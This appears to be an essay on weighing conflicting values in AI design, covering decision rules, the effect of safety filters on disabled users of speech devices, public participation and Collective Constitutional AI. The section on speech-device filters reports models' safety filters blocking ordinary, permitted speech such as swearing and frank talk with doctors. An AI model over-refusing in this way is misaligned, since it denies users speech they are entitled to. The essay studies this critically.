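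Even a well-chosen formula leaves out parts of what makes a decision fair. Fairness depends partly on procedure. In the United States, firing someone because of race is illegal, although firing the same person for another reason may be legal. US regulators' 80% guideline compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups. Computer scientists have turned it into a formal measure of bias, but in law it is only the first step. The employer can then argue that its selection test was necessary for the job, and the applicant can reply that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative. What counts as fair also depends on context and changes as people argue about it, which a formula fixed in software doesn't allow for.

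Next, people often declare the problem solved and move on. Selbst and colleagues borrow the term "rhetorical closure" for this. For example, an AI company could define misuse prevention as refusing 99% of a list of 1,000 known harmful requests. Once the model passes, managers may stop asking about misuse, even though attackers can write requests that aren't on the list and nobody outside the company helped choose what went on it.

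Engineers can still use formulas. In an abstract that the Delft Design for Values Institute reproduces, Kroes and van de Poel compare measuring values with measuring physical quantities. Physicists can rely on networks of well-tested theories, whereas anyone measuring a value needs further value judgements to decide what to measure. They conclude that such measurements aren't objective but needn't be arbitrary, since technical codes and standards can help people reach a justified consensus. This seems right, provided that people who disagree with a formula can see it and have some way to get it reconsidered.

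### Three rules and three different winners

Suppose a company has a model with the dual-use ability to find software flaws. The team is considering three versions: one with no filter, one with a narrow filter that blocks requests for working attacks, and one with a broad filter that blocks most questions about security. The team scores each version on three values, from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). The scores are invented.

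| | Usefulness to defenders | Misuse prevention | Fair access | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 9 | 2 | 9 | 20 | 2 |
| Narrow filter | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Broad filter | 3 | 9 | 4 | 16 | 3 |

If the team picks the version with the highest total score, it will release the model with no filter. If it picks the version whose lowest score is highest, to protect the worst-scoring value, it will use the narrow filter. If it requires a score of at least 7 for misuse prevention, only the broad filter qualifies. The team can agree on every score and still choose any of the three versions, depending on the rule, so choosing a rule is a value judgement.

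A weighted sum has the same problem. If misuse prevention counts double, the totals become 22, 24 and 25, and the broad filter wins. The narrow filter wins only if misuse prevention counts between 1.5 and about 1.67 times as much as each of the other values, and few people are likely to have moral views that precise. In a sum, a large enough gain in usefulness can also make up for any amount of misuse. The same is true of cost-benefit analysis, which uses money as the common unit.

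A minimum threshold prevents that, but someone has to justify the number. Lowering the misuse minimum from 7 to 6 would allow the narrow filter. Keeping it at 7 and also requiring 5 for usefulness would rule out every version, so the team would have to release nothing or design something new.

Ranking versions by their lowest score protects whichever value would score worst, but it ignores the other scores. A version that scored 10, 5 and 10 would rank below the narrow filter, which scored 6 on all three values, although many people would prefer the version with the two tens.

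It is natural to hope for a better rule that everyone could accept, but a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 limits what such a rule can do. Arrow was studying how to combine voters' preferences, and the proof also works if each value "votes" by ranking the designs. Suppose there are at least two values and three designs, and the team knows only how each value ranks them. Then no rule can meet all of these conditions:

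- It works for any set of rankings.
- It produces a complete and consistent overall ranking.
- If every value ranks one design above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two designs doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
- No single value dictates the result.

Majority voting between pairs of options can put A above B, B above C and C above A, which leaves no overall winner.

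The theorem doesn't apply if teams assume that scores for different values can be compared, rather than relying on rankings alone. When they add scores, they assume that a point of fair access is worth a fixed amount of misuse prevention. When they compare designs by their lowest scores, they assume that a 2 for misuse prevention is worse than a 3 for usefulness. In another abstract on the Delft Design for Values Institute's page, van de Poel warns that such methods may require more information than designers have. Teams can avoid these comparisons by setting a threshold for each value, but several designs may meet all the thresholds, or none may.

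The rules suit different conflicts. A sum is reasonable when the same people gain and lose and would accept the trade themselves, such as a slightly slower app in exchange for longer battery life. A minimum makes more sense when a design could seriously harm people who get nothing from it, as with misuse. The team should agree on the rule before anyone sees the scores, so that a manager with a favourite design can't look for the rule that makes it win.

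### Redefining the value or redesigning the product

Sometimes a conflict depends on how the team has defined one of the values, and a better definition makes it easier to resolve. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* reports a 2020 lecture in which van de Poel discussed cars that scan parked vehicles for parking violations. If privacy means that people consent to data collection, the city would have to ask every driver, which is hardly practical. If it means collecting as little data as possible, the city could immediately delete the records of correctly parked vehicles and still fine the others.

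Makers of household fridges faced a harder conflict in the 1990s, when they needed to replace a coolant that damages the ozone layer. In the family of chemicals they were considering, gases with more hydrogen atoms broke down sooner in the atmosphere but also burned more easily. The engineers couldn't change the chemistry, but they could have changed their definition of safety from a coolant that doesn't burn to a low risk of fire in a kitchen, which also depends on how much coolant the fridge contains and how well the maker seals it.

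Redefinition is easy to abuse, because a company can define a value as whatever its product already does. A sensible check is to ask the people who cared about the old definition whether the new one still protects what they worried about. Drivers might accept the deletion of parking records, but a user manipulated by an assistant probably wouldn't accept "the user clicked agree" as a definition of autonomy.

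Engineers can also invent a design that eases the conflict. In 1953 a flood broke many dikes in the Dutch province of Zeeland and killed more than 1,800 people. The government then planned to dam several inlets, including the Eastern Scheldt, a large estuary. From the late 1960s, environmentalists and fishermen objected that a dam would keep out the tides and the salt water, harming wildlife and fishing. The fishermen suggested raising the surrounding dikes instead, which would have been best for the ecosystem but probably less safe than a dam.

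In June 1972 a group of students from Delft and Wageningen proposed a barrier that would stay open unless a flood threatened. Engineers completed such a barrier in 1986. *Values in water* (Doorn, 2018) quotes Queen Beatrix at the completion ceremony: "The Delta Works are complete. Zeeland is safe."

According to the Amsterdam Economic Board, van de Poel used the barrier to argue that designers shouldn't avoid conflicting demands, because these can lead to new solutions. The barrier was still a compromise, since a solid dam would have been safer and higher dikes would have disturbed the estuary less. But it did far better on both values together than either of these older plans. It also drew on both kinds of knowledge, as the protesters made it impossible to ignore the estuary and people trained in engineering and landscape design designed a structure that took account of it.

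The team with the three filters could look for something similar. The model could write a working attack only for someone who proves that they control the program in question, perhaps by posting a code on its official page. A volunteer could do this as easily as a bank. If this version scored 8, 8 and 7, it would have the highest total and the best lowest score, and it would meet the misuse minimum of 7, so the team could choose it under any of the three rules. But engineers would first have to stop attackers from copying public code into a new project and claiming it as their own. The model would also refuse independent researchers who look for flaws in other people's programs, so the 7 for fair access might be too high.

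### When a safety filter silences its user

Some people who can't speak use devices that read aloud what they type. Typing can be slow and tiring, so researchers have built devices that use a language model to complete the sentences. Fiannaca and colleagues observed that the models' safety filters limited what people could say by blocking swear words and conversations about "taboo" interests such as smoking. People also need these devices for frank conversations with doctors and intimate ones with their partners. In an earlier interview study, people with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles, greatly valued sounding like themselves, and some withdrew socially when they couldn't.

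A developer who averaged a filter's scores over all users would hardly notice people who use speech devices, because there are so few of them. Scoring each group separately and looking at the lowest score would reveal the problem but not explain it, and the explanation matters for the design. A company that runs a public chatbot can reasonably define safety as never producing offensive language, because people will treat the chatbot's words as the company's. On a speech device, the words belong to the user, and a filter lets a software company stop that user from swearing, which other adults are free to do.

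Fiannaca and colleagues also argue that disabled people are often willing to accept more risk in return for what a technology lets them do. A developer who makes that decision for them denies them the dignity of choosing and continues a long history of treating disabled people like children.

Fiannaca and colleagues suggest filters that developers can adjust. The makers of a public chatbot could set a strict level, while the makers of a speech device could let the user choose the level. This eases the conflict much as the storm barrier did, but it leaves open who may loosen the filter. Requiring proof of a disability would force people to reveal private medical information. Fiannaca and colleagues would mostly let individuals choose, with possible exceptions for simple categories such as young children.

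They also recommend a technique from value sensitive design called value dams and flows. Designers look for features that even a few stakeholders strongly oppose (dams) and features that many would welcome (flows). They try to avoid the dams before adding the flows. A filter that stops someone from speaking frankly to a doctor would be a dam, no matter how much other customers liked it.

The argument for letting users control the filter doesn't extend to dangerous requests. On a speech device, the main risk that Fiannaca and colleagues discuss is that a listener takes offence. If someone asks the same model how to grow a pathogen, strangers bear the risk, and the user's autonomy can't justify that risk. Developers would therefore need to separate the filters, so that users could turn off the one for bad language but not the one for weapons. Their short position paper draws on their own research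 experience. They didn't test adjustable filters, so it offers no evidence on how people would set them.

### Do these methods change designs?

In 2018 Haiyi Zhu and colleagues proposed a way to apply value sensitive design to algorithms. In "value-sensitive algorithm design", engineers draw on stakeholders' knowledge and feedback while they are still creating an algorithm. They illustrated the method with software for recruiting volunteers to Wikipedia projects. Since then researchers have produced dozens of toolkits, and a few have studied what happens when people use them.

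The most direct evidence comes from Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values and Harms*. Their toolkit has a library of eight things AI can do, such as forecasting and generating, and 24 cards that link values to possible harms. They first showed videos of it to 30 design professionals, who rated its usefulness at 6.47 out of 7 but their likelihood of adopting it at 5.57. Many didn't want to leave the programs they already worked in.

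This version also asked designers to score each value on a slider, and 21 of the 30 objected that the numbers were arbitrary. One asked, "What's the difference between a 5 and a 6 on Trust?" The three filters are open to the same objection, since a misuse minimum of 6 instead of 7 would let through a different product. The researchers removed the sliders and added a map where designers label the axes with two values and discuss where their ideas fall.

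They then watched 12 designers use the new version for about 45 minutes each and interviewed them. One was sketching a study tool that suggested breaks when it detected stress. After placing the autonomy card next to another value, the designer realised that the tool took the decision away from the student, and restructured the whole idea. Another had designed a personalised neighbourhood feed for each resident, then added a shared one because people who each see a different neighbourhood might not be living together in any real sense. Eleven of the 12 came up with specific features only after using the cards. Designers who saw the harm cards in the first ten minutes made 3.26 substantial changes on average, compared with 1.84 for those who saw them later.

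The designs changed in sensible directions, but it is less clear how much of this the toolkit caused. The study had no group working without it, and the designers who considered harms early may have been more thoughtful to begin with. The researchers also made the toolkit, ran the sessions and judged which changes were substantial. Everyone in the sample was a designer, and Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues acknowledge that engineers and product managers, who are often rewarded for speed, may react differently to a tool designed to slow them down.

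van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert (2024), in *Developing and evaluating a design method for positive artificial intelligence*, followed three projects for longer. Their method asks designers to find out what wellbeing means in a particular setting, choose ways to measure it, design for it, build the result, and then keep checking. Three master's students used it to design a dating app that looks beyond appearance, a food app that considers company as well as calories, and a music feature that leads listeners to unfamiliar genres.

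Seventeen experts then read an illustrated story about each design and gave the designs moderately high ratings for likely effect on wellbeing, feasibility and appeal to a company. The last rating is useful because a design that no company would want to build won't help anyone. But the stories were about ideal users, and two of the experts found them too positive. The students also had weekly coaching from the method's inventors, and the study didn't compare them with students who were simply told to design for wellbeing. Even with the coaching, the students found the research on wellbeing overwhelming, and one said, "You don't really know when you are doing it right."

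*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* covers an earlier stage, when a team is still deciding which values matter. In the study, 71 master's students in information systems looked at a bike courier app, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine platform. They answered questions based on utilitarianism, virtue ethics and deontology (duty ethics), similar to the three questions in the IEEE 7000 standard. They described 1,471 implications, of which 1,264 concerned values or virtues.

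The students' ideas differed across the three theories. Utilitarianism produced the most, 583, but many were familiar ones such as privacy, health and productivity. Virtue ethics produced 386, including the worry that a child with a constant digital companion might become less brave. Deontology produced 295, including principles such as freedom and equality that often didn't come up under the other two theories. The students answered the deontology question last, so the order may explain some of the differences.

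The students mentioned values concerning individuals almost five times as often as social ones, and only one idea in the study concerned the environment. Using three moral theories didn't make up for the absence of people with other concerns. The students also only identified values, so the study can't show whether a longer list leads to a better product.

People from different disciplines also need help understanding one another. For *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (2024), Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues ran four workshops in which 17 early-career AI researchers, nearly all students, tried two toolkits. Examples and open-ended questions helped the participants connect values to AI systems. But Sadek and colleagues also cite a review of 27 toolkits, which found that many focus on technical work and do little to help people communicate across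 disciplines. The toolkits tell teams to involve stakeholders but don't explain how to find them, which engineers may not already know.

None of these studies followed a team deciding what a frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose models) should be able to do. The participants were mostly students or designers working on single-purpose products that they didn't have to release. Moonshot faced a real conflict of this kind when it removed some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking training, but these studies offer no evidence on how a company in that position weighs the values involved. A designer with a deck of cards can also abandon an idea in a minute, whereas a company that notices the conflict after training a model may have to repeat months of work to change its mind.

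## What counts as participation, and what it can reach

The designers and students in those studies weighed values on behalf of other people, hardly any of whom took part. The obvious remedy is to include them, but "participation" can mean anything from reading a leaflet to casting a binding vote, so a company can say the public participated when it only gave people a leaflet to read.

### Degrees of participation

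In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American government on citizen involvement in rebuilding poor neighbourhoods, published a "ladder of citizen participation". Its eight rungs rank public processes by how much power they give citizens. The lowest two, manipulation and therapy, are ways of managing people and don't count as participation. Arnstein called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because citizens may hear and be heard but can't make anyone act. Only the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) give them real power.

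Four degrees of participation are probably enough for AI. They are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the participants and the company disagree. The table shows this for an invented case in which a company plans a two-hour daily limit on its chat assistant.

| Degree | What users can do | If they disagree with the company |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Read the company's reasons for the limit | They can complain or leave |
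| Being consulted | Tell the company that two hours is too short | The company can ignore them |
| Designing together | Work with the engineers on alternatives, such as a limit that each user sets | The company can still reject the result, but has to reject something its own staff helped to make |
| Deciding | Vote on the limit, or veto it | The company has to comply |

A process can give participants more power in some respects than in others. In *Participation in the age of foundation models*, Suresh and colleagues ask why a developer wants participation, what participants can influence, who takes part and in what form. Red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses, does fairly well on the last two questions, since the developer picks people for their expertise and may discuss the findings with them at length. But the developer alone decides what to fix. Because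 even a long discussion can concern a very small decision, it makes sense to ask first what participants can influence.

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) also look at who benefits, and they distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People participate through work when their labour or data improves a system, often without their consent or any pay. In consultation, designers ask for people's views during a short project and then leave. Participation as justice is a lasting partnership that benefits both sides, in which designers work with people and not merely for them. Sloane and colleagues think such a partnership is almost a contradiction in terms inside a company. They may be right about large firms, but their argument is less convincing for a school or clinic that builds its own tool.

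### Labellers, moderators and the thumbs-down button

Suppose a contractor compares pairs of answers and picks the better one, and a developer trains its model on these choices. This data labeller affects the model's behaviour more directly than almost any member of the public will, but the developer writes the instructions on what counts as better and can discard the ratings. It seems best to say that labellers participate in making a model but not in deciding what it should be, and a company shouldn't present their ratings as the public's views. Suresh and colleagues similarly place this kind of rating at the consultation end of the scale on all four of their questions.

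A user who clicks a thumbs-down button conveys even less, because the click doesn't tell the company whether the answer was wrong, rude or dangerous. If users know that someone will read the clicks and may act on them, clicking is a weak form of consultation. If they don't know that a click may help to train the next model, it is closer to unpaid work, like solving the picture puzzles that websites use to check that a visitor is human. Sloane and colleagues recommend asking people for consent to such work, letting them opt out and offering to pay those who take part.

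Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed twelve researchers, developers, activists and data workers about positions like these. They define secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems without a direct contract with one. The term only partly overlaps with "indirect stakeholders". A volunteer who writes for Wikipedia is a secondary stakeholder because the articles train models, even if the volunteer also uses a chatbot every day. The classmate in a fake nude is an indirect stakeholder whether or not she has contributed data.

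Ajmani and colleagues adapt Arnstein's ladder into three rungs: being informed, consenting and having agency, meaning the ability to shape the outcome. Each rung requires the ones below it, because consent means little if people don't know what they are agreeing to. Fiona (all the names are pseudonyms) took a job as a content moderator after recruiters said it "might be slightly challenging". She had to watch gruesome videos of the war in her home country, and she didn't realise her work was training an AI system. Katie labelled images for an online marketplace and stopped when a task involved photographs of border crossings, because she realised someone might use the result for a purpose she opposed. Sabrina, a volunteer moderator, knew that companies trained models on her community's posts, but her only choices were to accept this or leave the community.

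Falen's experience was much better. She used her clinical expertise to label therapy sessions for a mental health company whose aim she supported, and she could refuse a session that was too distressing. So paid labellers can be informed about their work and consent to it, though even Falen didn't decide what the company built.

The developers and researchers in the study often wanted to do better but found they couldn't at scale. Maddie, who trained models on public datasets, wrote articles to tell people how companies use their writing, but called the effort "hollow" because she couldn't know whether it reached the people whose data she was using. Twelve interviews can't show how common these problems are, and recruitment was partly through advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, where people with grievances are easier to find. The interviews do show that the failures happen at different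 points. Fiona lacked information, while Sabrina had it but lacked a choice, so a clearer notice would have helped only Fiona.

### Two arguments for participation

The practical argument for participation is that affected people know things designers don't, that this knowledge would help designers build better systems, and that participation is a good way to learn it. The first claim is well supported for specific tools. The blind women in India who wanted software to guess strangers' gender had reasons that no accuracy test would have uncovered. The claim is weaker for harms that nobody has experienced. A nurse knows how tired colleagues bypass a password rule, but has no special insight into whether a model could help someone design a virus.

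Whether participation brings out this knowledge depends on how designers run it. One researcher whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed found out what farmers needed, built an agricultural tool, let the farmers use it and improved it before release. But designers are unlikely to learn much if they try to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them, as many participatory AI projects have done, according to a review that Ajmani and colleagues cite.

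Even if all three claims are true, they justify only consultation. Once the designers have learned what the nurse knows, this argument gives them no reason to let the nurse vote.

The political argument goes further. People should have a say in what governs them, and therefore in AI systems, because these govern people too. But AI systems vary widely in how much they do this. A score that helps decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail clearly governs the defendant, while a chatbot that suggests recipes doesn't govern its users, who can close it. The argument is strongest for people who can't opt out, such as patients of a hospital that someone attacks with a model's help, many of whom will never have used the model.

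Someone could object that people in a democracy already have a say through elections and laws. *ONION* (Makovska, Fletcher and Stoyanovich, 2025) lists the possible replacement of democratic governance among the dangers of participatory AI, following *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022). A company's panel of customers answers to nobody outside the company, and managers could use the panel to argue against regulation. The best reply is probably that laws are slow and general, and leave companies many decisions that affect people. Participation can give people a say in those decisions without replacing the law.

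An older project, *WeBuildAI* (2019), offers some support for both arguments. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a food charity whose software had to choose which organisation would receive each donation. Sending food to the neediest places could mean longer drives for volunteers, and the people involved disagreed about how to balance need against distance. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a computer model of their own priorities, partly by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. For every donation, each model's choices counted as its owner's votes. Participants thought this method was fairer, and it also distributed donations more fairly. The process also revealed inconsistencies in the staff's earlier decisions.

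This came close to letting people decide, but it worked because the charity made the same kind of choice repeatedly and knew whom it affected. Few projects have gone as far. In *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) find that most projects consult people briefly or in a single phase, while experts keep control of defining the problem and deploying the system. They held four workshops in Montréal and used them to develop a proposal to give communities a right of veto. All twenty participants were researchers, industry practitioners or civil society advocates, so we don't yet know how many of those communities want the job of exercising a veto.

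### Who counts as the public

If people should have a say, someone has to decide which people. Dai (2026) considers three answers in *Who is the public?*, a write-up of discussions at a small conference in Berkeley about using public feedback to judge AI.

The public could be the model's users. Dai has studied posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and thinks they revealed what ChatGPT users cared about, but calls those users "a very particular choice" of public. Records of real conversations show what people do with a model, but not why or what happens to them afterwards. They also leave out everyone who is affected by the model but doesn't use it.

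Researchers can instead recruit people for a study or poll and ask exactly what they want to know. Academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 American states, and the people at the conference weren't sure how this affects who takes part. Dai wouldn't trust a poll result beyond one significant figure, but polls can still reveal large differences. In results shown at the conference, AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A company that surveyed only its customers could therefore get the opposite answer from one that surveyed the country.

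The public could also be anyone who wants to report a problem. Their reports can reveal harms that no researcher thought to ask about. But people can only report harms they notice, and someone whom a chatbot has skilfully manipulated may not realise it.

### The Snohomish County assembly

Organisers can choose participants at random from a whole population instead of relying on volunteers or customers. In 2026 Snohomish County, near Seattle, did this to decide how its own services should use AI. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, the organiser, Civic Genius, mailed 15,000 letters to random addresses and used software to randomly select a representative group of 40 residents. They met over three weekends in May and June. Sanford (2026), in *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, reports 29 members, each paid $500.

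The selection was less random than it sounds, because people could ignore the letter, and those who cared about AI were probably more likely to answer it. But paying participants and balancing the group must have brought in some people who would never attend an ordinary public hearing.

The members heard from law and IT professors, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, then voted anonymously on their phones. A proposal needed 80% support to pass, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 35 of more than 50 proposals passed. Members wanted humans to make all final decisions, and wanted staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails. They also asked for legal recourse for residents whose data leaks, and for an oversight board of independent experts, community members and county employees.

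One proposal was that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department or type of job. It got 79%. If all 29 members voted, one more vote would have carried it. A threshold that high gives the recommendations more weight, but it lets a small minority block a proposal on the most divisive questions. (The final report still listed proposals with between 50% and 80% as having "broad support".)

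Members had limited control over the agenda. The county was already using AI tools, and one member who had hoped to "basically just stop everything" came to accept that this wasn't an option. When several members wanted to discuss the environment, facilitators steered them back to what the county directly controls. Those members wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the organisers put them in an appendix after some negotiation. No county staff spoke to the assembly. The county said this protected the assembly's independence, but several members wanted to hear from the people they were writing policy for, and a councilmember agreed.

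The county's response has been less impressive so far. The council had promised only to "formally receive" the recommendations. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* dates the presentation of the final report to 8 July, and Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*, reported the council's recognition of the work a few days later. Councilmembers said they would consider adopting the proposals. Two of them were due to speak at a New America event about the assembly in November, and the event's announcement described what the assembly's members had approved but mentioned nothing the county had adopted. The council did pause data centre construction for at least six months, but in June, before it had received the assembly's report (Richmond, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*,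 2026).

This process was consultation on Arnstein's ladder, though unusually thorough. The oversight board could give residents a continuing role if the county creates it. An evaluation may show more about how well the process worked, but the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* says that FIDE North America would both advise on the design and conduct the evaluation, so the organisation would partly be judging its own advice.

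### Objections

The most common objection to public participation is that ordinary people don't know enough. According to Barrett and Greene, who write about local government, Snohomish councilmember Jared Mead thought the assembly's members probably knew more about AI than the council that would vote on their proposals. If so, a lack of expertise is as much an objection to councils as to assemblies. Expertise also doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much risk other people should bear, though a virologist, for example, can estimate how much a model would help an attacker. The objection is stronger when applied to what members are taught, since three weekends of talks leave them dependent on whoever chose the speakers. Letting members call their own witnesses would reduce that dependence.

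Organised groups are a danger mainly when participation is open to anyone. A trade association can send paid staff to every hearing, while a volunteer who maintains obscure software has to take a day off work. Random selection makes an assembly harder to capture because nobody knows in advance who will be on it, but it doesn't protect the later stages. According to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*, Snohomish will still hold the usual public meetings and hearings before any decision. These let other residents object to the assembly's ideas, but they also give lobbyists another chance to influence the decision. Participation also takes money. One participant in the Montréal workshops said that monthly meetings would last only if the budget covered childcare and travel.

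Participation can also be a form of publicity, which Sloane and colleagues call "participation-washing". Their example is cities that require workshops before granting building permits. Experts may hold the workshop, ignore what people say and still get the permit. Designers have also used participatory methods when they expected the public to resist a product, which is a reason for suspicion even when the meetings are pleasant.

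One way to detect participation-washing is to ask whether any result of the consultation could have changed the decision. Before consulting people, a company could publish what is still undecided, whether dropping the product is an option, and what it will have to do with the result. Afterwards, it could list the recommendations it rejected and explain why. A company with good intentions can still fail this test if it consults people about a model it has already promised to customers.

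Some hazards are too dangerous to discuss in public. An assembly on biological weapons might need evidence that would help an attacker if it leaked, and O'Brien and colleagues chose a harmless stand-in for their experiments for a similar reason. This is a good reason to keep the technical details secret but a much weaker one to keep the public out of the decision, because people can discuss who should have access to a model, or what should happen when its tests are inconclusive, without seeing those details. They would have to trust someone's summary of the tests, though. A few members could examine the evidence under a duty of secrecy, as some legislators do with intelligence, but the other members would have to trust those few.

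### The participatory ceiling and the three layers

Even a sincere company with a well-chosen assembly would run into the participatory ceiling that Suresh and colleagues describe. Part of that ceiling comes from corporate control. Companies mostly protect their shareholders' interests, often aren't liable for what customers do with their models, and may fear that an outside partner will criticise them in public. A new liability law could change some of this.

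A general-purpose model has no specific setting, which limits what participants can say about it. Suresh and colleagues imagine a high-school teacher asked whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions" in a language model. Exercises that ask the public to help write a company's rules pose questions like this. The teacher may well have an opinion, but would have far more to say about an AI tutor in their own classroom.

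Suresh and colleagues therefore suggest adding participation at two levels above the general model, which they call the "foundation". The "subfloor" belongs to a whole domain, such as medicine or journalism, and the "surface" is one application in one place.

Suresh and colleagues illustrate this with software that listens to medical appointments and writes up the notes. At the domain level, patients' organisations could pool recordings of different accents and dialects, use them to improve a shared speech model, and check it for the risks they know about. An organisation in a mainly Black community might ask midwives which mistakes would be most dangerous for pregnant women. At the surface level, the patients and staff of one clinic could decide whether they want the software at all and how a patient can refuse it. Clinics would not each have to repeat the work done at the domain level,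 and the company that supplies the foundation would have to respond to demands from the levels above. The example is hypothetical, although Suresh and colleagues discussed each of their cases with an expert in the field.

Participation is easiest at the surface because people there can see whom a tool affects, try it and turn it down. A clinic, for example, can keep software out by refusing to use it. Participation works well for harms that arise in a particular use, such as clinical notes that misquote patients with strong accents, or harm to lonely pupils from a chat assistant their school gives them.

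This kind of participation works badly for many of the most dangerous capabilities, because they come from the general model a product is built on. The model under the clinic's note-taking software may also be able to write an attack on the clinic's mail server. The clinic can't remove that ability by refusing the software, since an attacker can reach the same model in other ways. Moonshot traced its model's growing hacking skill to its general training data and practice problems, which no clinic would ever see. Scandinavian unions had much the same difficulty with their vendors.

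Groups at the domain level can sometimes influence AI companies. In Suresh and colleagues' example from journalism, a single writer has too little power to stop AI companies from training on published articles, but a union could license its members' work collectively and set conditions. Hospitals could similarly refuse, as a group, to buy any model that can provide too much detail about dangerous viruses. But the developer might sell them a version without that capability and leave it in the others.

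They would have more power if they controlled something the capability depends on. The protein models described earlier needed data on a particular family of viruses before they could predict much about that family. The laboratories that produce such data and the people who would suffer in an outbreak could agree on who may train on it. Nobody has similar control over the data for hacking, because models learn to hack largely from ordinary code that is already public.

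## Asking the public what rules an AI model should follow

A clinic that turns down a note-taking tool does not change the general model the tool runs on. The company that built the model can still ask outsiders what rules the model should follow. Anthropic did so in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025, each with about a thousand people, and in 2026 Google DeepMind tested whether AI agents could speak for people in such discussions. The companies were only consulting people, since they could ignore what they heard. But the researchers described their methods in unusual detail, so readers can trace an opinion from a survey into a model and see who changed it on the way.

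### From an opinion to a trained model

The full process has six steps, and someone has to make choices at each of them.

1. The organisers choose a population, such as American adults or a product's users, and recruit a sample of it.
2. They collect views. Participants may write principles, vote on other people's, or rank a model's answers.
3. They combine the views, using a rule that settles how much disagreement a principle can survive.
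4. They turn the winning views into written instructions that a model can apply.
5. Developers train a model on those instructions.
6. They compare it with a baseline, ideally a model that differs only in its instructions.

The fifth step is easiest with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method in which a model grades answers against a list of written principles called a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that such a list makes public debate more feasible because people can read it, whereas they can't see why hired raters preferred one answer to another. That seems right, though readers can learn from the list only what the developer wanted, and the model may behave differently.

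### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that looks for ways to give the public a say in AI. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) believe this collaboration produced the first language model fine-tuned on principles written by members of the public.

They recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match for race because the survey company's tools didn't track it. They also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

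Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Each person had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 of those statements after moderation.

Polis finds agreement across groups in two stages. It first places participants on a map according to their votes, so that people who vote alike are close together, and divides the map into clusters (two in this case). It then estimates what share of each cluster agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares. The result, called group-aware consensus, runs from 0 to 1. Strong dissent in either group is enough to give a statement a low score. For example, a statement with 90% support in one group and 20% in the other scores only 0.18.

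To decide how many statements to keep, the researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, partly because a list of similar length was less likely to disrupt training. The cut-off score was 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have just missed it, with a score of 0.72.

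Huang and colleagues, rather than the participants, made several other choices too. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. They had several people independently merge similar statements by hand, so that popular ideas wouldn't count several times. They also reworded the remaining statements as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They are open about all this, and none of the choices looks unreasonable.

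Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) reports that the public's list had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's. Huang and colleagues found that about half the concepts in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also mostly described behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's included more about behaviour to avoid.

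The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They scored about the same on a broad knowledge test (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, including age, religion and disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

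Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. On harmlessness, they slightly favoured the model with Anthropic's constitution, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The difference was barely statistically significant, and its direction is uncertain because the paper labels the score inconsistently.

On questions from American opinion surveys, the model trained on the public's principles gave answers that were slightly less like the public's, by two or three percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, which people who asked for impartiality might want.

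This is good evidence that a developer can swap in publicly sourced principles without making a model less capable, but weaker evidence that the model does what the public asked. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

### Which principles win depends on how the votes are counted

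To see how much the third step matters, suppose 100 people vote on how a model should treat questions about breaking into computers. Seventy are ordinary users, and 30 look after computer systems for a living. The three principles they vote on conflict, so the constitution can include only one.

| Principle | Users who agree (of 70) | System staff who agree (of 30) | All who agree (of 100) | Group-aware consensus |
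|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every such question | 63 (90%) | 6 (20%) | 69 | 0.18 |
| Explain how attacks work but don't write one | 42 (60%) | 24 (80%) | 66 | 0.48 |
| Answer every such question | 7 (10%) | 27 (90%) | 34 | 0.09 |

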